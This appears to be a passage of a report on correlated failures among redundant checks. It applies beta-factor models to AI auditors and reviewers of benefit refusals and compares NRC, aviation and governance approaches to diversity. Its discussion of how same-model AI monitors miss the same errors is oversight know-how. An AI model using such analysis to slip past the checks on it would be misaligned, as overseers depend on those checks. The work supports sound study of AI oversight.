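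Ghanem and Al-Bander assume values for both inputs rather than measuring them. When they vary β from 0.80 to 0.95 and the reporting rate from 40% to 80%, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. Most of that range comes from β. A calculation from their formulas gives 3.0% to 11.7% when only β changes, and 4.0% to 7.9% when only the reporting rate changes. The model leaves out anything the human auditors might notice for themselves, so 5.9% is not an estimate of how well a real audit department would do. The model also leaves out false alarms.

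Some evidence suggests that 0.90 is plausible. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 missions in which one AI agent handed its work to another. When both agents were copies of the same small Mistral model, they failed together on 90.0% of the missions on which at least one failed. If the two failed equally often, the second failed on about 95% of the missions on which the first did, which would leave an auditor even less to catch than the 9.9% above. But the second agent worked from the first one's output and may have passed on its mistakes, so an auditor that goes back to the original invoices could do better.

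The same experiment gives a reason to doubt the credit that Ghanem and Al-Bander allow for changing vendors. Replacing one agent with a different model weakened the association between the agents' failures, but choosing that model from a different vendor made no further significant difference.

The model also compares two ways of spending an audit budget. An external firm that uses the audited system's own model family detects and reports 8.9% of the faults that depend on the reviewer's judgement. An internal team with unrelated models and tamper-proof records detects and reports 51.6%, even though it is less likely to report what it finds. The second figure assumes a β of 0.05 for the unrelated models. With the β of 0.46 from the judge panel, it falls to 30.6%, still more than three times the external firm's rate.

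### What data on pairs cannot show

Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculations, objected that the judge panel's average correlation describes only pairs of judges. Correlations between pairs cannot distinguish a shared component from varying difficulty, as the earlier example with easy and hard cases showed. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept this objection and now report it in their paper. In their model, some faults are missed by every same-model reviewer, and each reviewer misses the others with the same probability q. If difficulty varies instead, each fault has its own probability of being missed.

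Both models can give 10% for one reviewer and 4.94% for two. They diverge from the third reviewer on:

| Reviewers | Common-cause model | Varying difficulty, no floor | Varying difficulty, 1% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| 2 | 4.94% | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.20% | 3.33% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% | 1.5% |

The 1.5% is calculated from the same assumptions, and the other figures come from the paper. With nine reviewers, the common-cause model predicts five times as many undetected faults as the model without a floor.

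The floor of 4.6% is the highest that the pair data allow. Reviewers' misses are correlated because some faults are harder than others, and the correlation determines how much difficulty varies. The common-cause model assumes that all faults outside the floor are equally hard, so the model attributes all of the variation to the floor. If some of those faults are harder than others, they account for part of the variation, and the floor must be lower and could be zero. The β of 0.46 is therefore an upper limit, rather than an estimate, for that miss rate and correlation.

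Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that for three or more models, no statistic calculated from pairs can determine how often all of them are wrong. Reliability engineers have the same problem with hardware. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, set six failure models to the same beta factor for pairs. With a β of 0.5 and 30 components, the average number of components lost in the first failure ranged from about 2 to 15 across the models. More data on pairs does not help, and Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that under the wrong model of dependence, more data only narrows the margin of error around a wrong answer.

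Data on three reviewers begin to distinguish the models, but only with many planted faults. By a standard sample-size calculation, an auditor would need about 1,500 faults to tell 4.65% from 3.20%, and well over 100,000 to tell 3.33% from 3.20%. With nine reviewers, about 200 faults would be enough to tell 4.64% from 0.94%. Joint data on larger groups can also reduce the need for a model. Bhardwaj and colleagues used measurements on four agents to calculate the lowest reliability consistent with the data, without assuming anything about dependence. Using fourteen statistics instead of ten raised this guaranteed minimum from 25% to 41%. Four agents have four individual failure rates and six pairs, so the four additional statistics were presumably for the triples.

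The published counts for Kohli's panel of nine judges include how often all nine were wrong, which makes it possible to test the model that Ghanem and Al-Bander fitted to the panel's correlation. The calculation below, which is not Kohli's, uses the panel's average error rate of 32.5% and correlation of 0.39, and treats the judges as equally accurate.

| | All nine wrong | All nine right |
|---|---|---|
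| Common-cause model | 15.8% | 11.6% |
| Varying difficulty, no floor | 4.7% | 28.8% |
| Kohli's counts | 5.1% | 29.0% |

The panel behind the 0.46 figure fits the difficulty model much better. Its floor, if it has one, is at most about 5.1%, so β for the whole panel is at most the 0.16 calculated earlier. But several copies of one model might well have a higher floor than judges from seven model families.

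Chen's data suggest the opposite. Of 330 competition mathematics problems given to 67 AI models, 17 (5.2%) were answered wrongly by every model. A standard statistical model fitted to pairs of AI models predicted 2.1%. The discrepancy was absent for two models and grew as Chen added more, as one would expect if a few problems are too hard for every model. However, mistakes in the answer key would produce the same pattern, and 17 problems is a small sample. The format of the questions also mattered. At least one model correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions. But when Chen removed the answer options from 79 such questions, which makes the task more like summarising a case file, every model failed on 10 of them.

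None of this measures the floor for several auditors from one model family. Ghanem and Al-Bander write that β for AI audits "remains unmeasured". They propose planting known faults in AI agents and having same-model panels of increasing size look for them. They would then estimate a separate β for each kind of fault.

### Four checks on one wrong refusal

The benefit case can show how much this uncertainty matters. In this illustration, the internal reviewer, the tribunal, the ombudsman and the newspaper all rely on one AI model. Every wrong refusal reaches all four, and each misses 20% of these refusals.

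If their misses are independent, all four miss 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, of wrong refusals. If nothing is known about the dependence between them, the answer could be anything from 0 to 20%. With a β of 0.3, the shared model defeats all four on 0.3 × 20%, or 6%, of wrong refusals. The value of q that brings each check's total to 20% is 0.149, so all four miss

0.06 + 0.94 × 0.149⁴ = 0.0605

or about 6.0%. For an agency that wrongly refuses 10,000 claims a year, that is about 605 people whose refusals nobody corrects, compared with 16 if the checks were independent.

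The agency's critics might propose adding a fifth check that uses the same model, halving the miss rate of every existing check, or making one of the four fully independent of the others, with its miss rate still at 20%. The table gives the share of wrong refusals that would get past every check. The lowest β is the top of the IEC range for programmable electronics, and the highest is slightly above the largest value implied by *Auditing AI peer reviewers*.

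| | β = 0.05 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four checks on one model | 1.1% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Add a fifth check on the same model | 1.0% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Halve every miss rate | 0.5% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Make one of the four fully independent | 0.3% | 1.3% | 2.4% |

The size of the risk varies about tenfold between the first and last columns, and existing data give little reason to prefer one column to another. The remedies rank in the same order in all three columns. An independent check helps most because it catches 80% of the errors in the floor. Halving every miss rate halves the floor, and a fifth check on the same model cannot reduce it. The order changes only below a β of about 0.02, where the floor is so low that the separate misses matter more, because halving four separate miss rates divides their product by sixteen.

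An agency could therefore choose between these remedies without knowing β, provided that each remedy has its stated effect. The total falls to 3.0% only if the remedy that halves every miss rate also halves the misses that the shared model causes. Training that does not affect the shared cause, as in the example at the start, would keep the total at 6.0%.

Full independence is harder still, because a tribunal that switches to an unrelated model may still read the agency's scanned file. If half of the common misses came from the file and half from the old model, the switch lowers the total only to 3.6%, a worse result than halving every miss rate would give. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) reports a more extreme result from a simulation in which three AI reviewers decided by majority. When all three received the same faulty evidence, giving them different model labels reduced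 wrong approvals only from 97.3% to 96.8%. Giving them separate routes to the evidence reduced wrong approvals to 6.7%. The programmers built the shared fault into the simulation, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but not how common it is.

Somebody also has to act when a check catches an error. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, include this step in a beta-factor model of three AI agents that vote on which hazard warnings apply to a chemical. They too assume the common-cause share instead of measuring it. In their model, the step that combines the votes can fail, and adding agents cannot make the system more reliable than that step. If the agency ignored or lost 1% of the corrections it received, the best result for a β of 0.3 would rise from 1.3% to 2.2%.

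Tunctürk and colleagues also define the common share as a fraction of the best agent's failures, because a cause that defeats every agent cannot occur more often than the best agent fails. If the tribunal missed 5% of wrong refusals, at most 5% could get past all four checks. A very good check can therefore limit the damage even if it is not independent of the others.

The order of the remedies still depends on having a floor. The next table repeats the illustration with varying difficulty and no floor. Each column has the same miss rate and joint misses for pairs as the column for that β in the previous table. Halving the miss rates here leaves the correlation between checks unchanged.

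| | Pairs as for β = 0.05 | Pairs as for β = 0.3 | Pairs as for β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four checks on one model | 0.35% | 2.6% | 8.0% |
| Add a fifth check on the same model | 0.11% | 1.7% | 6.9% |
| Halve every miss rate | 0.05% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| Make one of the four fully independent | 0.24% | 0.8% | 1.9% |

An independent check is still the best remedy when the correlation is high. In the middle column it is about as good as halving the miss rates, and in the first column even a fifth check on the same model works better than an independent check. Data on three or more checks would therefore help an agency choose a remedy as well as estimate the risk.

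In the benefit case, however, one part of the floor is already known, because the scanning fault defeats every check that works from the scanned file. The agency therefore has reason to trust the order in the first table and to use an independent check that does not start from that file.

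## Diversity requirements and what they would mean for AI

A regulator can require an independent check without knowing the beta factor. The NRC does this for the digital systems that control and protect reactors. According to the NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely a hidden defect is to disable several redundant systems at once. The agency therefore has applicants assume such a failure has happened and show that the plant would still be safe.

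### Reactor rules from 1993 to 2026

With older analogue equipment, engineers could usually assume that shared failures developed slowly, through corrosion or wear. Preckshot, in *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, a guide that the NRC published in 1994 as NUREG/CR-6303, explains that software ended this assumption. The year before, the agency's commissioners had approved a policy with four points:

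1. The applicant assesses whether the plant's defences are deep and diverse enough to cope with shared failures.
2. For every event in the plant's accident analysis, the applicant assumes each possible shared failure in turn and works out what would happen under realistic conditions.
3. If a shared failure could disable a safety function, the plant needs a diverse backup that performs the same function or a different one. The applicant must document why the same failure is unlikely to affect the backup.
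4. The control room needs displays and manual controls that are independent of the safety computers.

The backup can be ordinary equipment if its quality is high enough, and operators can act as the backup if they have enough time and information. The NRC's commissioners resisted more detailed rules. When the staff wrote that some controls "shall be hardwired", the commissioners approved this only as general guidance, to be applied case by case.

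Preckshot considers it impossible to list every software error in advance. Analysts instead divide the system into blocks. A block is the smallest part whose internal failures will not spread to other equipment. They then assume that all identical blocks fail together and produce the most harmful credible output. In the benefit case, an analyst would assume that every copy of model family A writes a fluent summary that omits the doctor's letter, and ask which of the four bodies would still notice the omission.

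In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022) asked the NRC's commissioners, on behalf of the staff, to accept risk-based arguments even for designs with no diverse automatic backup. The commissioners agreed in May 2023 (SRM-SECY-22-0076). Under the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*, the depth of the assessment depends on how much the system matters to risk. Reviewers apply the policy using the 2024 revision of Branch Technical Position 7-19, which was still the latest in August 2026, according to the index of the NRC's *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports*.

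An applicant can now avoid adding a diverse backup in several ways. The most demanding is testing, which has to cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs. A program that only compares two page counts might pass, but nobody could test a language model on every possible case file. The applicant can also show that the system already contains enough diversity, provided that the failure of a shared resource or maintenance tool could not defeat all the diverse parts. A third way is to show that the consequences of a common-cause failure would be tolerable. For expected events such as a loss of outside power, this means a radiation release of no more than 10% of the dose guideline.

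An applicant taking the risk-informed route must show that the shared failure would add little to the plant's overall risk, or that other measures deal with it adequately. Otherwise, the plant must have a diverse backup. The NRC warns reviewers that some plant risk models leave out the details of digital systems and some of the links between them. It also does not want applicants to rely too heavily on calculated changes in accident frequency, and expects them to keep sufficient safety margins. A benefits agency could hardly use this route now, because it would need to know how often all four checks miss the same error.

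The agency could still set priorities. The NRC expects a more rigorous assessment of the system that shuts down a reactor than of the control room's air conditioning, and the agency could likewise spend more effort on its summarising tool than on software that acknowledges letters. But the NRC assesses connected systems at the level of the most important one. By that standard, the agency would have to assess the document scanner as rigorously as the most important of the four checks that depend on it.

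Ma and colleagues point out that the diversity requirements mainly target external digital failures, such as the failed login service in the benefit case. An institution also needs a defence against two summaries omitting the same information.

The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposes adding to the regulations a requirement that the design of safety systems address common-cause failures that could defeat them. The 1991 version of the standard, which the regulations now cite, has no such clause. Applicants could choose how to comply, and diversity is one option.

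### Six kinds of diversity

Preckshot divides diversity into six kinds and ranks the ways of achieving each by their effect.

| Kind | Most effective form | Least effective form |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Different technologies, such as analogue and digital | Different arrangement of the parts |
| Equipment | Different makers with fundamentally different designs | Different versions of one design |
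| Function | Different physical mechanisms, such as control rods and boron | Different response times |
| Human | Different companies | Different testers or installers |
| Signal | Different quantities measured by different physical effects, such as pressure and neutron flux | The same quantity measured by a second set of similar sensors |
| Software | Different algorithms and program structure | Different programming languages |

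Some differences protect against common-cause failure less than they appear to. Engineers once counted it as diversity to pair a relay that shuts a reactor down when it loses power with one that does so when it receives power. This worked less well than they had expected, and in software a single instruction can reverse the logic. Asking one AI model for reasons to refuse a claim and then for reasons to grant it is a similarly easy change. If the model overlooks a doctor's letter, neither answer will mention it.

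Diversity also cannot replace independence. If two different systems depend on each other, Preckshot assumes that they fail together.

Companies that applied the 1994 guide had trouble deciding how much diversity was enough. The NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems*, published in 2010 as NUREG/CR-7007, tried to answer this by studying reactors in several countries and practice in four other industries. It groups acceptable combinations into three strategies:

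- **Strategy A** uses fundamentally different technologies. The Sizewell plant in Britain has a primary protection system based on microprocessors and an analogue secondary one.
- **Strategy B** uses different approaches within one technology. Olkiluoto 3 in Finland combines ordinary processors with programmable logic chips.
- **Strategy C** uses different architectures within one approach, such as two makes of microprocessor.

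All three strategies also use different design companies, functions and signals, so a plant that relies on two makes of microprocessor needs other differences too. The strategies are based on established practice rather than measured reliability, and the NRC acknowledges that nobody can yet quantify the effect of diversity. The 2010 guide includes a scoring method, but current NRC guidance warns that nobody has benchmarked it and that applicants should not rely on it alone.

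### How aircraft makers varied their flight computers

The FAA does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. An older edition of the industry standard for complex aircraft systems, SAE ARP 4754, encourages dissimilar designs because engineers can rarely guarantee that the requirements for such a system are complete and correct. It adds that the credit a design gets should depend on which errors the dissimilarity covers.

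Airbus applied the idea to the computers that move an aircraft's control surfaces. Each aircraft has primary computers and secondary ones that can take over with simpler control laws.

| Aircraft | Primary computers | Secondary computers |
|---|---|---|
| A320 (1988) | Two, from Thomson-CSF, with Motorola processors | Three, from SFENA and Aerospatiale, with Intel processors |
| A340 (1992) | Three, from Aerospatiale, with Intel 80386 processors | Two, from Aerospatiale with Sextant hardware, with Intel 80186 processors |
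| A380 (2007) | Three, from Thales, with PowerPC processors | Three, from Diehl Aerospace, with a different processor |

Each of these computers is a pair. One half sends commands, and the other calculates what the commands should be. On the A340, if the halves disagree by too much for too long, the pair disconnects itself and a standby takes over. On the A320, separate teams programmed the two halves, in Pascal and C for the primary computers and in assembler and Pascal for the secondary ones.

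The computers still had some things in common. Both halves of an A320 pair followed the same functional requirements, so a mistake in those requirements could have affected both. The A340's processors came from one Intel family, and one company supplied both systems. Thales, which supplied the A380's primary computers, is a partner in the joint venture Diehl Aerospace. The aircraft also had duplicate sensors measuring the same quantities, which is the weakest form of signal diversity on Preckshot's list.

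Each of the Boeing 777's three primary flight computers contains three different processors, which run programs compiled from the same source code. This protects against a faulty processor or compiler, but not against a mistake in the source code. Similarly, an agency and a tribunal that ran the same AI model on different cloud hosts would be protected against a fault at one host, but not against a flaw in the model.

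Methods from aviation do not transfer easily. The NRC notes that flight computers work continuously and their faults are easy to observe, while a reactor's protection system may have an undetected fault for years before it is needed. A tool that leaves out letters is more like the reactor's system, because it can seem to work normally for years. Comparing the outputs of two tools, as Airbus does with flight computers, would help only if the second tool was likely to include the letter that the first left out.

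### Equivalents for checks that use AI

The table below adapts the six kinds of diversity to the benefit case. It is illustrative, since neither the nuclear nor the aviation rules were written for AI summaries.

| Measure | Kind of diversity | Coupling factor it removes | What can still defeat both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule-based check, for example that every listed document is in the file | Design | The AI model and its training data | Errors that no rule covers, an incomplete list |
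| Another vendor with another model family | Equipment | Faults specific to one model | Similar training data, hard cases, the file |
| Staggered updates | Equipment, in its weakest form | A new fault that reaches every body at once | Faults present in both versions |
| A hearing, or a search for patterns across many refusals | Function | The shared task of judging one set of papers | Facts that neither method brings out |
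| A share of cases decided without AI, by different staff | Human | The AI's influence on those decisions | The file, the manual, common training |
| Papers taken directly from the claimant, or a call to the doctor | Signal | The agency's scanned file | A shared model that also reads the new papers |
| Separate instructions and retrieval sources | Software | A faulty template or manual | The model, the file |
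| A manual fallback that staff maintain and practise | Independent manual controls | The AI service and the login service | Errors that nobody notices while the AI is running |

In the benefit case, giving the four bodies different evidence deserves priority, because the scanning fault caused nearly all the risk in the fault tree. All of a reactor's lines of defence rely on sensors, and Preckshot considers it a serious safety concern that a common sensor failure should not disable more than one of them. The scanned file is the equivalent of a common sensor for the four bodies, so if they bought four different models, all four would still receive the same faulty input.

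Staggered updates are cheap and work best against faults that show up quickly. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, so a customer who had waited a day would have avoided the crash. A week's delay would do little against a fault that silently drops handwritten letters, unless someone used the week to test the new version. When an update fixes a security hole, delaying it also leaves systems vulnerable for longer.

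The manual fallback works only if it doesn't depend on the parts that have failed. The NRC's example is to connect manual controls downstream of the equipment that a shared failure could affect. An agency's equivalent would be staff who can open the original papers and issue a decision without the login service. Even then, the fallback mainly protects against outages, because nobody switches to it when a summary looks complete.

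### Whether a second vendor is enough

An institution could easily satisfy a rule requiring two vendors without gaining much diversity. Preckshot warns that two suppliers may buy the same circuit board from one manufacturer and put their own labels on it. He ranks one maker with two fundamentally different designs above two makers of the same design. The official and the tribunal in the benefit case have different vendors, but both vendors resell model family A.

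The measured correlations showed that even a different model family brings only a limited gain. Tieman and Markou argue that a different provider, architecture or training procedure does not ensure that two models fail independently. They recommend comparing whole configurations, including instructions, memory and tools, when models work as agents. In four example pairs tested on difficult science questions, the most similar pair gave the same wrong answer to 46.5% of the questions that at least one of the two models got wrong, while the least similar pair did so for only 2.1%. Differences in accuracy probably explain part of this range. Still, a buyer would learn more from testing two particular models on the same files than from checking that they have different makers.

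Preckshot's standard for digital equipment seems about right for AI. He would accept two computer systems as diverse if they had different hardware from different makers, plus either some software diversity or some diversity of function and signal. A tribunal that switched to another model family and took papers directly from claimants would remove two coupling factors.

### Objections to diversity

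The most obvious objection is cost. Other industries rely on deliberate diversity less than nuclear power does, and the NRC attributes this partly to limits on size, weight and money, and partly to a willingness to accept some risk. But some measures require fairly little extra work. Suppose a case takes a clerk 40 minutes without AI and 30 minutes with it, a saving similar to the one in the Los Angeles experiment. With AI, 1,000 cases take 500 hours. Deciding 100 of them without AI adds about 17 hours, or 3%. Deciding those 100 both ways, so the office can compare the results, adds about 67 hours, or 13%.

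A second system may also be worse than the first. Preckshot cautions that a company with little experience of reactor protection may guarantee diversity but also "many fundamental errors". The same could be true of a small vendor's model or a hurried clerk. But the second check only needs to be good at catching the errors that the first one misses. In the earlier example of one model with two sets of instructions, each tool misses 10% of errors, and the second misses 58% of those that got past the first. A clerk who misses 40% of all errors, independently of the AI, would be a better second check, because the pair would miss 4.0% of errors instead of 5.8%. This advantage would shrink if the same cases were hard for both. A weak second check may also raise many false alarms, which this comparison leaves out.

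More systems also mean more connections between them, and somebody has to decide which system takes priority when they disagree. The NRC asks reviewers to examine this decision and to consider backups that act when they should not. It notes that operators can take longer to sort out a partial response falsely reported as a success than a complete failure. If an agency's second tool automatically corrected the first tool's summaries, it could introduce errors that would be hard to trace. Having the second tool send the case and the original papers to a person would be safer, though more work.

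Finally, people may lose the skills needed for a manual fallback. The NRC accepts manual action as a backup only if an evaluation shows that operators can perform it reliably and in time. It also requires applicants to show that ordinary equipment kept on standby will work, while equipment in continuous use is held to less demanding quality requirements. By the same reasoning, an office should prefer a fallback that staff use every week. Deciding a share of cases without AI gives staff that practice and provides the sample needed to measure how strongly reviewers depend on the tool. The office would still need a plan for the backlog, because the staff who decide 1,000 cases with AI could decide only 750 in the same time without it.

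### What current rules require

Rules on AI focus mostly on whether the people who check a system are independent. The British government's 2026 toolkit for public-sector AI treats independence as a yes-or-no question. So do the professional codes for auditors, which Ghanem and Al-Bander describe as concerned with people and money.

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose separate grades for who controls the auditor, which technical components it shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. The lowest of the three becomes the overall grade. An auditor that is well paid and legally independent but uses the same model, tools and host as the audited system would therefore get a zero overall.

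The EU's AI Act has one rule that resembles a redundancy requirement. When a system identifies a person remotely from biometric data, such as an image of their face, two people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. The EU has postponed this rule along with its other requirements for high-risk systems. The rule does not require a second model, so both people could be looking at the same misleading output.

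Financial regulation focuses more on suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Before a firm buys a computing service for a critical function, it must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm already depends on the same supplier or a closely connected one. The firm can still choose that supplier after weighing the alternatives. Firms must also keep registers of their computing contracts, which help supervisors identify the suppliers that many firms depend on. Courts, ombudsmen and newspapers have no such common register. A useful one would have to name the underlying model as well as the vendor.

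None of these rules requires two checks to use different AI models. The NRC asks for evidence that one failure is unlikely to disable both the main system and its backup, but it does not prescribe a technology. A similar rule for public bodies could require an agency to assume that every copy of its model leaves out the same decisive document, and to name the check that would still catch the error. The agency could comply by using a hearing, a rule-based check or a different model, but not by buying the same model from another vendor.

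## Public agencies as redundant parts

An agency that names a tribunal as its backup is treating the tribunal like a standby pump. Unlike a pump, a person might work less hard because there is a backup. Political scientists began applying reliability theory to government in 1969 and have argued since about how far the comparison holds.

### Landau's defence of duplication

Martin Landau opened *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) with a flight that had a rudder problem. The pilot landed safely by compensating with other features of the aircraft. Landau credited the reliability of airliners to this kind of redundancy and defended it in government, where the usual view was that duplication is waste. The pilot had used different equipment, not an identical spare, so the example is closer to functional diversity than to duplication.

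Landau also argued that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021). If nobody outside the benefits agency looks at a claim, a wrong refusal looks the same as a right one. Landau thought that managers who remove every overlap to save money act as if they already know the best way to do the job, when often they do not.

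Some American lawyers later used the same reasoning to defend overlapping welfare programmes. *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (Doran, 2011) describes their argument that having both food stamps and a tax credit for low earners relieves poverty more reliably than having only one, because each should succeed or fail independently of the other. But a person who struggles with official forms might miss out on both. Doran attributes such overlap to congressional committees with overlapping responsibilities, each of which creates its own programmes. By 2011 the federal government had 47 programmes for employment and training and 82 for teacher quality. If this duplication arose mostly by accident, as he argues, there is little reason to think that anyone checked whether the programmes would fail together.

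### Buses, trains and an earthquake

Bendor (1980) tested Landau's idea on real agencies in *Redundancy in Public Transit*, research that led to his 1985 book *Parallel Systems*. In the San Francisco Bay Area, separate agencies ran overlapping bus and rail services. The bus agency had two long strikes, and the rail agency had mechanical trouble and labour disputes. Because the agencies were almost completely independent, a failure at one did not impair the other, and the combined system was more reliable than either agency alone.

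In Washington, D.C., one agency ran both buses and trains. It did better than Bendor expected, largely because the rail system had a conservative technical design, although managers neglected the ageing buses. A single well-designed component can evidently be quite reliable. Bendor's third case, in Minneapolis–St Paul, concerned competition between planning bodies. He thought competition might make them search harder for alternatives, which would be a benefit even if no agency ever failed.

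The Bay Area system had a harder test in 1989, when an earthquake closed the Bay Bridge. ACCESS Magazine's *Redundancy* reports that motorists used other bridges and many commuters switched to the rail tunnel under the bay, which had plenty of unused capacity. An earthquake is an obvious common cause of failure, and this one might have disabled the tunnel too.

These cases support Landau, but passengers can see that a bridge is closed or a bus has not come, and can choose another route. A claimant whose doctor's letter is missing from the file may not know that anything has gone wrong.

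### Stopping bad decisions and good ones

Extra checks can also stop things that should go ahead. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended Landau's theory to cover both kinds of error and applied it to NASA before and after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. NASA could launch an unsafe shuttle or hold back a safe one. If several offices must all approve a launch, an unsafe shuttle flies only if every office misses the danger, but any one office can delay a safe flight. If any one office could authorise a launch, needless delays would be rare but accidents more likely.

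The night before the Challenger accident, engineers at the company that made the shuttle's boosters advised against launching in the cold. This check caught the error but did not stop the launch. The engineers' managers withdrew the advice after NASA officials challenged it, and the people who made the final decision never heard about it.

Suppose any one of four independent checks can stop a decision, and each misses 20% of bad decisions and wrongly stops 5% of good ones. As in the earlier illustration, only 0.16% of bad decisions pass. But a good decision goes ahead only if all four checks pass it, so they stop 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%, of good decisions.

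Correlation lets more bad decisions through and stops fewer good ones. If the four checks always agreed, they would perform like a single check, passing 20% of bad decisions and stopping 5% of good ones. The table also shows results for a beta factor of 0.3 for both kinds of error, and for rules that require more than one objection.

| Objections needed to stop a decision | Bad decisions that pass, if independent | Good decisions stopped, if independent | Bad decisions that pass, β = 0.3 | Good decisions stopped, β = 0.3 |
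|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16% | 18.5% | 6.0% | 14.8% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 1.4% | 7.1% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 18.1% | 0.05% | 16.2% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 59.0% | less than 0.001% | 50.7% | 1.5% |

If the checks are independent, letting a single objection decide reduces the share of bad decisions that pass from 2.7% to 0.16%. With a beta factor of 0.3, that share falls only from 7.1% to 6.0%, while the share of good decisions stopped rises from 2.2% to 14.8%. Out of 1,000 refusals, of which 200 are wrong, the single-objection rule would then correct about two more wrong refusals and overturn about 100 more correct ones. Some people would accept that trade-off, since a wrongly refused claimant may have nothing to live on, but they should know that shared errors greatly increase the number of correct refusals overturned for each wrong one corrected.

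Extra checks also burden the people under review. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues studied partnerships between government and private contractors in China and found that overlap between public bodies raised the contractors' cost of complying with the rules. Claimants who have to send the same papers to four offices face a similar burden, and some will give up before reaching the one that would have helped.

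### Guards who rely on each other

The analysis so far has assumed that each check works equally hard however many others there are. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, questioned this assumption after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when experts were urging Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. He warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure, for three reasons.

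Adding redundant parts can add hidden common causes of failure. Each extra guard at a site, for example, might be working for the attackers. If one guard in 1,000 were disloyal, a force of five would have a 0.5% chance of including a disloyal guard, and a force of 20 would have a 2% chance. One insider could defeat the whole force by, say, opening a gate. Similarly, if every new body that reviews benefit claims can edit the shared case file, more people could damage the file that all the others read.

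**Shirking.** People may leave work to others doing the same job. In Sagan's illustration, one guard working alone is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that no public data supported this figure or any other. He showed how much the result changes if each new guard instead multiplies the effectiveness of the others by 0.85 or 0.95. The table shows the results for his examples, assuming one successful guard is enough.

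| Guards | Each loses 15 points per extra guard | Multiplied by 0.85 | Multiplied by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn considers multiplication more plausible, because many sites employ large guard forces and the people who run them evidently do not think six guards are useless. A second guard helps in all three versions, but they differ on how soon further guards stop helping. Bunn accepts that theory alone cannot settle this.

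Redundancy can lead to overcompensation, in which people who feel protected take greater risks. NASA had tolerated damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters partly because each seal had a backup, but the cold stiffened both. A benefits agency might likewise decide claims more hastily if it expects others to correct its mistakes. Suppose it wrongly refuses 50 people, and a single check that misses 20% of errors leaves 10 of them without the money. Four such checks with a beta factor of 0.3 would leave three. If the agency then wrongly refused three times as many people, nine would go without, only one fewer than with the single check. Managers who believed the checks were independent would see little danger, because by multiplying the four miss rates they would still predict that fewer than one person would go without.

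Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) used a computer simulation of a generic security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common causes. A simulation can show that a mechanism follows from certain assumptions about guards, but not that real guards behave that way.

### Why a second agency may make the first work less

Sagan's illustration assumes that effort falls, whereas Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) treats effort as a choice. In his game-theoretic model, a political principal, such as a legislature, decides how many agents should handle a task. The agents, whose policy preferences may conflict with the principal's, choose their policies or how hard to work. One result is that several agents can be less effective than one, because each would rather leave the work to the others.

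An example much simpler than Ting's model shows how this can happen. Two officials read the same files, each of which contains an error. A careful reading catches 80% of errors and a quick one catches 20%. Both officials value a caught error at 100 points, whoever catches it, and each counts the time and effort of reading carefully as a loss of 30 points.

An official who works alone reads carefully, because the extra 60% chance of catching the error is worth 60 points. If a colleague is also reading carefully, the official's care matters only for the 20% of errors that the colleague misses, so it is worth 12 points, too little to justify the effort. If the colleague is skimming, it is worth 48 points, which is enough. Each official therefore wants to read carefully only if the other skims.

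If two officials agree that one of them will read carefully, 16% of errors get past both, slightly better than the 20% that one official would miss alone. Without an agreement, the game also has an equilibrium in which each reads carefully half the time. Each then misses half of the errors, and 25% get past both, so the pair does worse than a single official even though their misses are independent.

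Ting also finds that redundancy can help a principal whose aims differ from those of the agents, but it is less useful if even one agent already wants roughly what the principal wants. It can be unnecessary if the principal can take the job away from the agent. A legislature that wants accurate decisions therefore has more reason to maintain a tribunal if the agency cares mainly about saving money.

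This reasoning depends on knowing what agencies want, but Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, reports a general consensus that nobody knows. Various theories assume that officials seek larger budgets, more power, more autonomy or more leisure. Agencies do not always try to expand. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, argued before the Supreme Court that it had no authority to regulate greenhouse gases. When a rival appears, an agency might work harder to protect its jurisdiction, or it might leave the difficult cases to the rival to avoid controversy.

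### When another check still helps

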